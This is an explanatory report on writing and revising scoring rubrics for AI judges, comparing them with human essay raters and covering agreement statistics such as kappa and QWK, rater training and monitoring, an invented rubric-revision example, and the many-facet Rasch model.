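# Refining scoring rubrics for AI judges: what human grading and test development teach, and where the comparison fails

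## Rubrics, raters and AI judges: the concepts needed

A rubric is a written scoring guide that names the criteria, meaning the qualities a scorer should judge, and describes work at each score level. Examination bodies write rubrics so that many human raters, working separately, will give the same essay roughly the same score. Developers of AI systems now give language models similar guides and have them score text, often text written by other models. A language model in this role is called an AI judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" in much of the literature. Its users write a rubric, review the scores and revise the rubric if they are unhappy with some of them, much as test developers have done with human raters for decades.

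Both groups have to apply criteria that can be read in more than one way. For the criterion "uses evidence well", one reader looks for plenty of evidence, another checks whether the evidence bears on the claim, and a third wants the writer to explain how it does. An essay that strings together four accurate quotations without comment does well with the first reader and badly with the third, though neither has misread the criterion, because it doesn't specify which of these qualities to score. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from the American testing organisation behind the GRE, starts from this difficulty, explaining that raters usually cannot mark an open-ended answer simply right or wrong, as they could a multiple-choice answer, and that the scoring instructions therefore matter as much as the questions.

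*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem more precisely. Suppose a scorer must choose yes or no but, on reflection, would accept either. The recorded choice doesn't show that the other was also reasonable. Letting the scorer tick every reasonable option would keep that information, and so would a "maybe" option reserved for such cases. Without this information, a person and a model may seem to disagree when they have only resolved the same ambiguity differently.

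### What goes into a rubric, and what the scores are for

With a holistic rubric, the scorer weighs everything at once and gives a single score, such as 4 out of 6. With an analytic rubric, the scorer judges each criterion separately (evidence, organisation, grammar), and a formula may then combine the results. Holistic scoring is quicker, but a single score gives a student or developer little idea of what went wrong. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software framework for AI judging that uses analytic scoring by default, partly because separate scores let a developer find the criterion on which scorers disagree. The framework's criteria can be binary (met or unmet), ordinal (ordered levels) or nominal (unordered categories, such as the main type of error).

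They also borrow some advice on wording from educational measurement. Two scorers can both check "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources", but each has to decide what "excellent" means in "demonstrates excellent research". A criterion such as "accurate and well-written" combines two qualities in one score, so nobody can tell which one a low score reflects.

However, checkable wording can move a criterion further from what it was meant to measure. Scorers will agree more easily on whether there are three peer-reviewed sources, but those sources may be irrelevant to the argument.

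The construct is the quality that the scores should measure, such as skill in argument. Reliability is how far scores repeat across raters, occasions or runs. Validity is how far evidence supports reading the scores as measures of the construct. Validity needs some reliability, because scores that vary at random cannot track a construct, but reliable scores can still be invalid. For example, a scorer who gave one point per hundred words would be almost perfectly reliable but would be measuring length. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, an overview of research on human scoring, points out that raters can agree closely and still score inaccurately. One would expect this if they all misread a criterion in the same way.

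### One call to an AI judge

A call is one request to the model and one reply. The request, or prompt, usually contains general instructions, the rubric or a single criterion from it, the question, and the answer to be scored. The reply contains a score and often a short reason, in a fixed format that a program can read.

Rao and Callison-Burch call the model separately for each criterion. Their standard prompt for a binary criterion tells the model to ignore the answer's overall quality, choose between "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess", and add one or two sentences citing the text. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) instead put all five criteria for the essay in Brazil's national school-leaving examination into one prompt. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Models sometimes returned scores that were not on this scale, such as 100, which a rule fixed in advance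 changed to 80.

The explanation an AI judge gives for its score deserves some suspicion. Rao and Callison-Burch themselves regard such explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations that cannot replace human review. In the reply format they show, the verdict comes before the explanation. A language model writes its reply in order, so the explanation cannot have produced the verdict. A model that reasons at length before it replies is a different case.

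The same call can give different scores on different runs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives the score 4 a probability of 60% and the score 3 a probability of 40%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 69% and 31%, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the 4.

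Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies in which AI judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Sunkavalli ran 12 judges at temperature 0.7, scored every essay at least three times, and re-ran a sample at temperature 0 with 11 of them. The temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variation, depending on the judge, so some judges' scores still varied considerably at temperature 0. Average scores moved by at most 9 points on the examination's 1,000-point scale, so lowering the temperature makes a judge's scores more consistent without bringing them closer to the human ones.

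Instead of scoring one answer at a time, a judge can be shown two answers and asked to pick the better one or declare a tie. The developer then doesn't have to define what earns a 4, and a judge that is harsh on everything is harsh on both answers. But a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good, and the order of the answers can affect the result. Norman and colleagues tested judges on pairs in both orders, so that a judge with no preference for a position would choose the first answer half the time. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, departed from one half by 0.19 and 0.13, although both had a self-agreement of at least 0.95 when they judged the same pairs again. High self-agreement doesn't rule out position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also agree with itself perfectly.

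### Raw agreement, kappa and QWK

To find out whether an AI judge can stand in for human raters, developers usually have a person and the judge score the same answers and then count the matches. Raw agreement, written *p*ₒ, is the share of answers on which the two scores are identical. Its weakness is that two scorers who both pass nearly everything will match on most answers whether or not they have read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

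$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₑ is chance agreement, the share of matches we would expect if each scorer kept the same overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose a person and an AI judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
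|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Human fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 passes and 5 fails, so raw agreement is 85%. By chance, both would pass an answer with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, which makes chance agreement 78%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which answers should fail. The human failed ten answers, and the judge failed only five of those. Ten of the judge's fifteen fails were answers the human had passed. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would have agreed with the human on 90 answers, five more than this judge did, but its kappa would be 0.

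Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the two scorers have the same fifteen disagreements but agree on 45 passes and 40 fails, raw agreement is still 85%, chance agreement falls to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.70. When one label dominates, a few disagreements can make kappa low even though the scorers agree on almost every item. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately lopsided validation sets, in one of which the human annotators had agreed on 49 of 50 items. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa, which seems better. Printing the table of counts is best, since readers can calculate every other figure from it.

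Published kappas are also worth checking against the formula. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with expert human preferences on MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, and found raw agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 85% and 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement on a balanced set of three labels (first answer better, second better, tie), but this cannot be the main explanation, because chance agreement with three equally common labels is only one third, and 85% raw agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.77. The handling of ties is a more likely cause. Their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that the human called a tie, and their kappa appears to include them. If so, the two numbers describe different sets of comparisons, and the gap is little evidence of chance agreement.

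Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense for essays scored from 1 to 6. Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. *DSBench* (2024), a benchmark for data-science agents, sets out the full recipe in one of its tasks. For a scale with *N* levels:

$$\mathrm{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

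*O*ᵢⱼ is the number of answers to which the human gave score *i* and the judge gave score *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, calculated from each scorer's totals as before. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) compares a judge that gives 5 to an essay worth 6 with a judge that gives it 1. The weights for those two errors are 0.04 and 1, so the larger error counts 25 times as much. On a two-level scale, QWK equals Cohen's kappa, so both are 0.32 in the pass/fail case above.

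QWK can be fairly high even when a rater often misses the exact score. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash score 100 chatbot conversations on four ordered criteria. It matched the reference score exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one step 85% to 93% of the time, and its highest QWK on any criterion was 0.72. That may be good enough for sorting answers roughly into strong and weak, but it may well not be for a pass mark that falls between two adjacent levels.

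QWK can be high even when the judge and the human never give the same score. Suppose the human scores are spread evenly from 2 to 6 and the judge scores every answer exactly one point lower. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and QWK is 0.80, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement on the conventional labels that *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adopts. *Beyond Holistic Scores* also warns that QWK shifts with the spread of scores and that its squared penalty may not match what the levels of a rubric mean. ETS declines to name a single threshold for all tests.

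### Rater effects and the two meanings of "calibration"

The judge in that invented case shows severity, a scorer's steady tendency to score lower than other scorers or than a reference. Halo occurs when a scorer's general impression of the work affects scores for criteria that should be judged separately. Rater drift is a change over time in how a scorer applies an unchanged rubric, for instance when scoring becomes more lenient or strict from one occasion to the next (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025, *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*). According to Eckes, severity and its opposite, leniency, are generally considered the most pervasive and damaging of these effects. Researchers have built statistical tools, including the many-facet Rasch model, to separate a scorer's severity from the quality of the work.

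People use "calibration" for two different responses to such effects. In *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) use it for a check on raters, who score a prepared set of essays to show that they understand the rubric and can apply it accurately across the whole scale. Raters who fall short need more training, perhaps with anchor responses, which are real answers with an agreed score. This report calls this process rater calibration. It changes neither the rubric nor the scores.

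Score adjustment, by contrast, changes scores after they are given, without changing how the scorer works. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a common form, in which a testing programme shifts the later scores by the difference between two rater groups' averages. The aim is only to make the two sets of scores comparable, so it usually doesn't matter which group was more accurate.

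Writers on AI judges use "calibrate" to mean both training a judge and adjusting its scores. Rao and Callison-Burch calibrate a judge by putting scored examples into its prompt, which resembles training a rater. Sunkavalli calibrates by adjusting a judge's scores against a sample of essays that humans have scored. Adding a constant to every score cannot change how the essays rank. Sunkavalli's corrections removed the steady offset but left each judge's disagreements with the human scores about particular essays. Adding a constant would not correct a judge that takes "uses evidence well" to mean "uses a lot of evidence".

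Some researchers see an AI judge as another rater, which its users should train, check and monitor much as examination programmes do with people. Others treat the rubric as text to optimise, and would rewrite it in whatever way brings the model's scores closest to trusted human ones. Still others think people discover their criteria by grading, so the rubric has to change as they learn what they want.

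## How examination programmes write, test and revise a rubric

Examination programmes put so much work into rubrics and rater training because graders disagree badly without them. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 teachers and analysed the 142 replies. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, reports that the marks for a single paper ranged over as much as 35 or 40 points out of 100, and that 22 teachers failed a paper that the student's own teacher had passed. Some schools had a pass mark of 70 and others 75, but this made little difference to the median marks.

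*What We Know About Grading*, a survey of grading research, lists the causes of variation in teachers' grades that early work of this kind identified. Differences between schools had no influence, and differences between teachers' general standards had some. It mattered more that teachers gave different weight to content and form and could not reliably tell apart papers of nearly equal merit. Agreed criteria might help with the weighting, but they won't make similar papers easier to tell apart. In 1915 Starch tried a coarser scale, on which teachers had to sort papers into five categories in the proportions of a normal distribution. Their average variability fell from 4.2 points to 2.8. Part of that drop was automatic, because teachers who must all use the same distribution cannot differ in overall severity.

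Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and the researchers deliberately left the grading uncontrolled. Of the papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's. If *r* is the correlation between two readers, the reliability of the average of *k* readers is roughly

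$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* at 0.31, a programme would need nine readers for every paper to reach a reliability of 0.80.

More than half of the variability was random or peculiar to individual readers. Most of the systematic differences came from five "schools of thought", which favoured ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. A rubric can resolve the differences between these schools by stating which qualities count. The random variability is harder to remove, and much of the procedure below is meant to reduce it.

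Brimi's own study, a replication of Starch and Elliott's, suggests that a shared list of qualities isn't enough. A school district trained 90 teachers to assess writing by the same traits, such as ideas, organisation and word choice, and they practised grading essays with them. Each teacher then devised a rubric from those traits and graded the same student paper. Among the 73 who used a 100-point scale, the scores ran from 50 to 96. The student argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi concedes that the graders' own views may have widened the spread. But the teachers had also chosen their own point values, so the shared traits didn't give them a common way to score.

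Examination programmes should monitor the quality of human scoring and correct systematic errors, according to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American research and professional associations publish jointly (described in Palermo, 2022, *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*).

### From the construct to the level descriptions

Test developers first write down the construct, for example the ability to support a claim with evidence in a short essay. ETS expects them to document how the rubric follows from it and to have independent reviewers look for missing content and unfair wording. It also wants them to find out how raters arrive at their scores, by having them think aloud while scoring or interviewing them afterwards. A rater may give an essay the right score for a bad reason, such as its length, and developers can't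 tell this from the score alone.

ETS illustrates its advice with two contrasting rubrics. The first, for a writing test, has five levels. The top level is for a well-articulated response with a clear meaning, and the middle level is for an obviously flawed response that still shows competence. The second, for a social studies question, awards one point for each accurate piece of evidence, up to two, and comes with notes on the question's content. This rubric leaves raters much less to interpret. It suits a question meant to test whether students know the evidence, but it would be a poor measure of whether they can argue from it.

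Most analytic rubrics are grids in which every criterion has the same number of levels. In *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) argue that this layout can distort scores. They studied the narrative-writing rubric of a large testing programme in Western Australia, where scores on different criteria moved together so closely that they looked like a halo effect. They traced this pattern to the rubric, though most people would have blamed the raters.

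No theory of learning predicts that every aspect of writing develops through the same number of distinguishable stages. If a criterion has more levels than raters can tell apart, they have to fall back on a general impression or repeat the score they gave on another criterion, and if it has too few, they cannot record differences they can see. The level descriptions also overlapped. A story with a beginning and a complication reached level 2 for "form of writing", and a text with two or more connected ideas reached level 2 for "text organisation". Such a story will almost certainly contain two connected ideas, so even a rater who considered each criterion separately would tend to give matching scores.

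Humphry and Heldsinger tried out the rubric, redesigned it and tried it out again, and found that abandoning the grid substantially reduced the problem. Developers can look for the same fault before any pilot by checking, for each level description, whether an answer that meets it would automatically meet a description under another criterion.

### Scoring the pilot answers and settling disputes

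The developers then give the task to a sample of students. This pilot produces answers that nobody foresaw when drafting the rubric, such as an essay that argues both sides and never chooses, or one that copies half the source text and comments on it shrewdly. Experts should score a selection of the answers independently before comparing results, because if they talk first, their agreement shows very little about whether the rubric is clear.

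The answers used to train and check raters need trustworthy scores. ETS asks for a true consensus among several content experts. McClellan (2010), then ETS's director of research on human scoring, writes in *Constructed-Response Scoring* that at least two experts at ETS independently verify each score used for monitoring.

When two scorers disagree, a programme can bring in a third or ask the two to talk until they settle on a score. Discussion is popular where money is short because it needs no third scorer. *I can see that* (Trace, Meier and Janssen, 2016) treats this discussion, called score negotiation, as a way for raters to develop shared interpretations of a rubric's categories. *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment* (Trace, Janssen and Meier, 2017) examines its effects using 524 scores from a university placement test in academic English. Negotiation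 left the raters' severity unchanged but greatly reduced their bias, meaning unusual harshness or leniency toward particular rubric categories or test takers. In interviews, three raters' comments indicated that the discussions had given them a more nuanced understanding of the categories.

That result is plausible, because two people arguing about one essay may well discover that they read "organisation" differently, while the harsher one has little reason to notice scoring everything half a point lower. But negotiation is designed to bring the discussed scores closer together, so some fall in measured bias is expected. Showing that the raters had learned something lasting would require their independent scores on later essays.

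The discussions can be useful evidence about a rubric. If experts keep arguing over the same phrase, the developers know where to start rewriting. *Rater Negotiation Scheme* (2020) sorts 99 recorded discussions among 30 teachers of English as a foreign language by the kinds of argumentative move the teachers made. *Using Inter-Rater Discourse to Trace the Origins of Disagreement* follows two experienced language teachers whose scores differed most on "task achievement". They talked mainly about the students' texts and the rating scale, but they also raised more subjective considerations.

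Consensus can also hide a fault in the rubric. ASCD's *The View from Somewhere*, a critique of rubrics from an American educators' association, describes teachers scoring a sixth grader's writing. All but one think it deserves a 4, the high score. The dissenter calls it vacuous and wants to give it no more than a 2. The session leader goes through the rubric's wording on mechanics, sentence fluency and organisation until the dissenter has to give in. The 4 is correct under the rubric, but if the programme means to measure good writing and a vacuous paper can get top marks, the dissenter has found a missing criterion. A team that records only the agreed 4 loses that information, so it makes sense to keep the original scores and the reasons for them alongside the consensus.

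### Choosing anchor responses

An anchor response shows raters what a level description means in practice. The phrase "somewhat conveys meaning" could cover a wide range of essays, and three real essays at that level narrow the range considerably. ETS wants the set of anchors to cover every score level and, within each level, the different approaches and styles that students use. If every top-scoring anchor is long and formal, raters may conclude that a short, plain answer cannot earn the top score. ETS also recommends including examples from the different groups of students who take the test, and examples of odd answers, so that raters know when to score such an answer and when to pass it to a more senior colleague.

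Clear examples show raters what a typical answer at each level looks like, but raters need most help with answers near the boundary between levels. A good training set therefore also includes pairs such as a weak 3 and a strong 2, with a note on what separates them. But borderline answers are unsuitable for testing raters, because a competent rater could reasonably choose either score. Programmes mix expert-scored answers, called validity responses, unannounced into a rater's work, and McClellan specifies that these should be clear and unambiguous examples.

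Experts can misjudge which answers are clear, so programmes keep statistics on the answers they choose. In ETS's writing-test illustration, staff review any validity or calibration response on which fewer than 60% of raters give the agreed score. A low agreement rate doesn't show whether the raters or the experts were mistaken, so staff check the agreed score and replace the response if that score is wrong. If the score is right but the answer is too close to a boundary, they may move it into training with a written explanation, because an answer that is harmful in one role can be useful in another. The corresponding threshold is 70% in ETS's other illustration, which covers short answers scored 0 to 2.

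### Training and qualifying raters

McClellan describes the usual training sequence. Raters study answers whose scores they know and discuss the reasons for those scores. They practise on further answers, alone or as a group. Then each rater scores a new set individually, and the trainer polls the group and explains the experts' score for each answer. Universities often call a similar exercise "norming", as in *An Effective Rubric Norming Process* (Schoepp, Danaher and Ater Kranov, 2018).

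Raters then take a qualification test. In the ETS procedure that McClellan describes, a rater who fails gets more training and a second attempt, and anyone who fails again may not score on that shift. Even raters who pass must take a calibration test again at the start of every shift.

Palermo describes a large American programme that tested about 1.7 million students in 11 states and territories in spring 2017. The short written answers in the study were scored from 0 to 2. Raters needed a four-year degree, an interview and references. They learned the rubric, studied anchors for every score point and completed practice sets with feedback. To qualify, they had to match the expert score on at least 70% of the answers in one of two ten-answer sets. They automatically failed a set if any of their scores was two points off, such as 0 for an answer worth 2.

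This is a weak test. Suppose a rater gives the correct score 60% of the time, independently on each answer, and ignore the rule about two-point errors. The chance of getting at least 7 out of 10 is

$$\sum_{j=7}^{10}\binom{10}{j}(0.6)^j(0.4)^{10-j}\approx 0.38$$

The rater fails both sets with probability 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.38, and so passes at least one with probability of about 0.62. The same calculation for other raters gives these results:

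| Rater's true accuracy | Chance of passing one set | Chance of passing at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (guessing among three scores) | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 17% | 31% |
| 60% | 38% | 62% |
| 70% | 65% | 88% |
| 80% | 88% | 99% |

So the test keeps out people who guess and lets in nearly all good raters, but it does little to separate an acceptable rater from a mediocre one. The rule on two-point errors would make the test stricter, by an amount that depends on how often a rater makes them. A longer test would help more. With 40 answers and the same 70% threshold, the 60% rater would pass a single attempt only about 13% of the time. Palermo cites earlier research that found that rater qualification tests generally have low reliability, largely because they are so short.

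The qualification tests are short, but they give some indication of how accurately a rater will score later. Raters who passed qualification despite giving a score two points off were later slightly less accurate than colleagues with similar agreement rates. The average gap from the expert score was 0.15 points across all raters, and theirs was 0.02 points larger. A rater's experience, level of education and current work as a teacher did not predict accuracy. McClellan regards content knowledge, usually established through credentials, as necessary but insufficient. Palermo's result doesn't contradict that, since everyone in the study had a degree, but it gives little reason to prefer a doctorate to a bachelor's degree when hiring.

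### Monitoring live scoring

Qualification lets weak raters through, so monitoring them during scoring matters a great deal. In Palermo's programme, validity responses made up 5% of the answers scored, and two raters independently scored 15% of answers. Supervisors used both sets of results to decide which raters' work to reread, and could then discuss particular mistakes with those raters.

Over time, validity responses test each rater on far more answers than the qualification sets do. Palermo analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters had given to validity responses, an average of about 485 per rater, spread over several tasks. That is enough to estimate a rater's accuracy quite closely, but collecting that many scores takes time. If one in every 20 answers is a validity response, a rater will have scored about 400 answers before a supervisor can compare 20 of them with known scores, so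 a programme that relies on validity responses alone could let a poor rater affect hundreds of students.

McClellan distinguishes four kinds of check, each of which can miss problems that another would catch.

| Check | Compares a rater's score with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backscoring (rereading by a supervisor) | The supervisor's own judgment | The supervisor may be wrong |
| Validity responses | A score agreed by experts | Clear examples don't test borderline judgment |
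| Double scoring | Another rater's independent score | Both raters may make the same mistake |
| Trend scoring | Scores given to the same answers in an earlier year | The earlier scores may have been wrong |

Double scoring can detect disagreement between raters that validity responses miss. Programmes select validity responses for their clarity, but they can choose the double-scored answers at random, so that unclear and borderline answers are included. A group of raters could do very well on the validity responses and still disagree on a third of the other answers.

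Trend scoring checks for rater drift between test administrations. In ETS's example for a writing test, staff mix 2,000 answers from the previous three years into current scoring without identifying them. If the new average for answers that originally received a given score has moved by more than 0.25 points, staff investigate. Palermo found no meaningful change in raters' average accuracy within a single scoring season, though individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day.

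### What to do with a faulty item

An item is a single task or question on a test. When its scores look wrong, the developers have to work out whether the fault lies in the task, the rubric, the materials or the people.

They start with the pilot statistics. If nearly every answer gets the same score, the item does little to distinguish students, perhaps because it is too easy or because one level description covers too much. They also calculate the item's discrimination, which is commonly the correlation between students' scores on this item and their scores on the rest of the test:

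$$r_i=\mathrm{corr}(X_i,\;T-X_i)$$

Here *X*ᵢ is a student's score on the item and *T* is the student's total score. Subtracting the item's score from the total keeps the item from being correlated with itself. A value near zero means that students who do well on the rest of the test do no better on this item than other students. Random scoring could cause this, and ETS points out that weak exemplars or training materials can too. But low discrimination isn't always a defect. Test developers include essays partly because, as McClellan explains, multiple-choice questions measure some complex skills poorly. An essay that measured such a skill well might correlate only modestly with scores on forty multiple-choice questions about grammar.

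Developers also check for differential functioning, where students of equal ability get different scores on an item depending on which group they belong to. They compare students from each group who have similar scores on the rest of the test, because group averages may differ simply because the groups differ in the skill itself. If students from poorer families score half a point lower on an essay about a ski holiday than other students with the same results elsewhere, they probably know less about ski holidays, and the remedy is a different topic. However, this comparison will conceal a disadvantage that affects a group equally across the whole test, and a test with only two essays provides very little to match on.

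Raters may also be unable to separate two adjacent levels. Double scoring might show, for example, that when one rater gives an answer a 3 on a five-level scale, a second rater gives it a 4 about as often as a 3. Merging the two levels will raise agreement, but so would almost any merger, because disagreements between merged levels no longer count. A better reason to merge is that students who received a 3 do as well on the rest of the test as students who received a 4. If the students who received a 4 do clearly better, the distinction is noisy but real, and it may be worth trying sharper descriptions or a pair of borderline anchors before merging.

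The pattern of errors usually suggests which repair to try. If one rater misscores validity responses that colleagues score correctly, the programme should retrain or remove that rater and, if necessary, have others rescore the work. If most raters misscore the same validity response, the experts should re-examine their own score. If raters have trouble at one boundary across many answers, they need better anchors or extra training on that boundary. If they differ on one criterion over the whole scale, the programme should check that criterion's wording first. If students have clearly misunderstood the task, changing the rubric will not help much, and the programme has to revise or drop the task.

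In Palermo's study, the particular answer accounted for 22% of the variation in scoring accuracy and the individual rater for only about 3%, while most of the rest was unexplained. Some answers are hard to score, which is a reason not to blame raters too quickly for inaccurate scores. However, these raters had all passed the qualification test and worked under supervision, and Palermo suggests that the figure for raters may be low partly because those procedures worked. Differences between untrained raters would presumably account for more of the variation.

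### An invented example: rewriting a vague criterion

This example and its numbers are invented. A programme pilots an essay task in which students read three short sources and argue for or against a new road around their town. One criterion is "uses evidence well", scored 0 (poorly), 1 (adequately) or 2 (well). Two raters independently score each of 100 essays. Their scores match on 80 essays for organisation and 78 for grammar, but on only 54 for evidence.

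The evidence scores appear on the left of this table, and the right side shows a second trial, which came later.

| | Pilot: second rater 0 | Pilot: 1 | Pilot: 2 | Retest: second rater 0 | Retest: 1 | Retest: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater 0 | 14 | 6 | 9 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| First rater 1 | 5 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 33 | 8 |
| First rater 2 | 10 | 9 | 22 | 1 | 7 | 23 |

Agreement in the pilot was low, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.24, and 19 essays received a 0 from one rater and a 2 from the other. If the raters had differed only on where to place the boundary between adjacent levels, nearly all their disagreements would have been by one point. The large number of two-point gaps suggests that the raters were judging different things.

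The team reads those 19 essays and finds that 15 of them quote the sources at length without comment. Some raters had rewarded the amount of evidence, and others had penalised the lack of explanation. Both groups scored organisation and grammar well, so the team has no reason to think them careless. Training the raters further on the old wording would have meant choosing one interpretation without writing it down.

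The team could get excellent agreement by awarding a 2 for three or more quotations, but the scores would then no longer measure the construct. It writes these descriptions instead:

- 2: The essay gives relevant evidence from the sources and explains how at least one piece supports the writer's claim.
- 1: The essay gives relevant evidence from the sources but does not explain how any of it supports the claim.
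- 0: The essay gives no relevant evidence from the sources.

The experts rescore the pilot essays under the new wording, because the old consensus scores no longer apply. They choose two essays as anchors, one with four quotations and no commentary, which now earns a 1, and one with a single well-explained figure, which earns a 2.

The team then tests the new version on another 100 essays, with raters who took no part in the discussion. These essays are a held-out set, meaning the team kept them out of the revision and uses them only for testing. Retesting on the original essays would mainly show that the team had found wording to fit them. On the new essays, the raters give the same score to 73, only one essay gets both a 0 and a 2, and QWK rises to 0.72.

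The remaining disagreements include a cluster between scores of 1 and 2. Many of these essays follow a quotation with a sentence like "this shows that the road is a bad idea", and raters differ on whether that counts as an explanation. Students half-explain things in too many ways for another rubric clause to cover, so the team adds two borderline anchors. One is just good enough for a 2 and the other falls just short, and each has a sentence giving the reason.

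Under the revised rubric, an essay that explains one piece of evidence gets the same score as one that explains four, and some teachers will think that is wrong. Whether they are right depends on what the exam is meant to measure, so it cannot be judged from the agreement figures.

### Why the wording stays fixed during live scoring

Suppose the same team had discovered the problem on the third day of live scoring, with 40,000 essays already done. If it changed the wording and carried on, an essay with four uncommented quotations might get a 2 before the change and a 1 after it. To treat students alike, the team would have to rescore the earlier essays. It would also have to rescore the anchors, the validity responses and the qualification sets, and the raters would have to qualify again because they had qualified on the old rubric.

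For this reason programmes revise the rubric during the pilot and between administrations, and normally freeze the wording once live scoring begins. They can still retrain raters, remove them, replace their scores or supply more examples. But ETS includes changes to the rubric among the possible responses when raters as a group perform unacceptably, and it also mentions clarifying points in the scoring materials. A mid-season note that "this shows" counts as an explanation, for example, would change scores just as a new level description would. A sensible test is whether any answer already scored would now get a different score. If so, the programme has changed the rubric and needs to rescore.

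ETS advises programmes to review their exemplars and agreed scores regularly between administrations, because students' ways of answering change and old examples stop being typical. Sometimes the correct answer changes too. In McClellan's example, a response that once deserved credit for calling Pluto a planet may no longer deserve it. Retraining raters to reproduce the old scores would then make no sense, so content experts have to decide whether the item can still be used to compare one year's students with another's.

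## The case for treating an AI judge as another rater

An AI judge does the same job as a human rater. People use its scores to pass a student, compare two chatbots or reward a model in training. Low scores from either can mean that the answers are weak, the criterion is hard to meet, or the scorer is harsh. If an AI judge averages 0.6 out of 2 on "uses evidence well" because it scores everything that low, a developer who rewrites the criterion will waste the effort.

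Examination researchers already have tools for telling these causes apart, and the tools don't depend on how a scorer arrives at a score. Severity, for example, is a pattern in the scores, so the term can apply to an AI judge as well as to a person. Eckes points out that agreement coefficients describe a group of raters and don't identify problems with any individual rater, which is a serious limitation for someone deciding whether to trust a particular judge.

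Rao and Callison-Burch built Autorubric, their scoring framework, partly because developers tend to treat a rubric as just a prompt and keep reinventing methods that educational testing worked out long ago. But they think position bias, sensitivity to prompt wording and a model's preference for its own output have no precedent in education. Sunkavalli goes further and analyses AI judges as raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, argue that ordinary agreement figures combine the answer, the criterion and the rater in one number, so nobody can see which one caused a problem.

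One advantage AI judges have over people for these methods is that repeated scoring costs little. Sunkavalli had every AI judge score every essay three times, which no examination programme could do with human raters. The whole study made more than 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model separates severity from the other causes of a low score. It extends a simpler model for tests marked right or wrong, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, set out both versions. The extended model adds the rater and the steps of the scoring scale:

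$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta_n-(\delta_i+\alpha_j+\tau_k)$$

Here *P*(*k*) is the probability that judge *j* gives answer *n* the score *k* on criterion *i*, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of that score against the one just below it. The right side has four terms:

- *θ*ₙ is the quality of the answer. Better answers make the higher score more likely.
- *δ*ᵢ is the difficulty of the criterion. Most answers might meet "stays on the topic" and few might meet "answers the main counterargument".
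- *α*ⱼ is the severity of the judge.
- *τ*ₖ is the threshold for the step from *k* − 1 to *k*. On a six-point scale, moving from 5 to 6 may take much more than moving from 2 to 3.

All four terms are expressed in logits, so a severe judge and a difficult criterion lower the odds in the same way.

For example, an answer of quality 1.0 might be graded on a met-or-unmet criterion with a difficulty of 0.2 and a threshold of 0. For a lenient judge with a severity of −0.5, the sum is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.3, and the probability of "met" is 1/(1 + *e*^−1.3), or 0.79. For a harsh judge with a severity of +1.0, the sum is −0.2 and the probability is 0.45. The same answer will probably pass the criterion with the lenient judge but is more likely to fail than pass with the harsh one.

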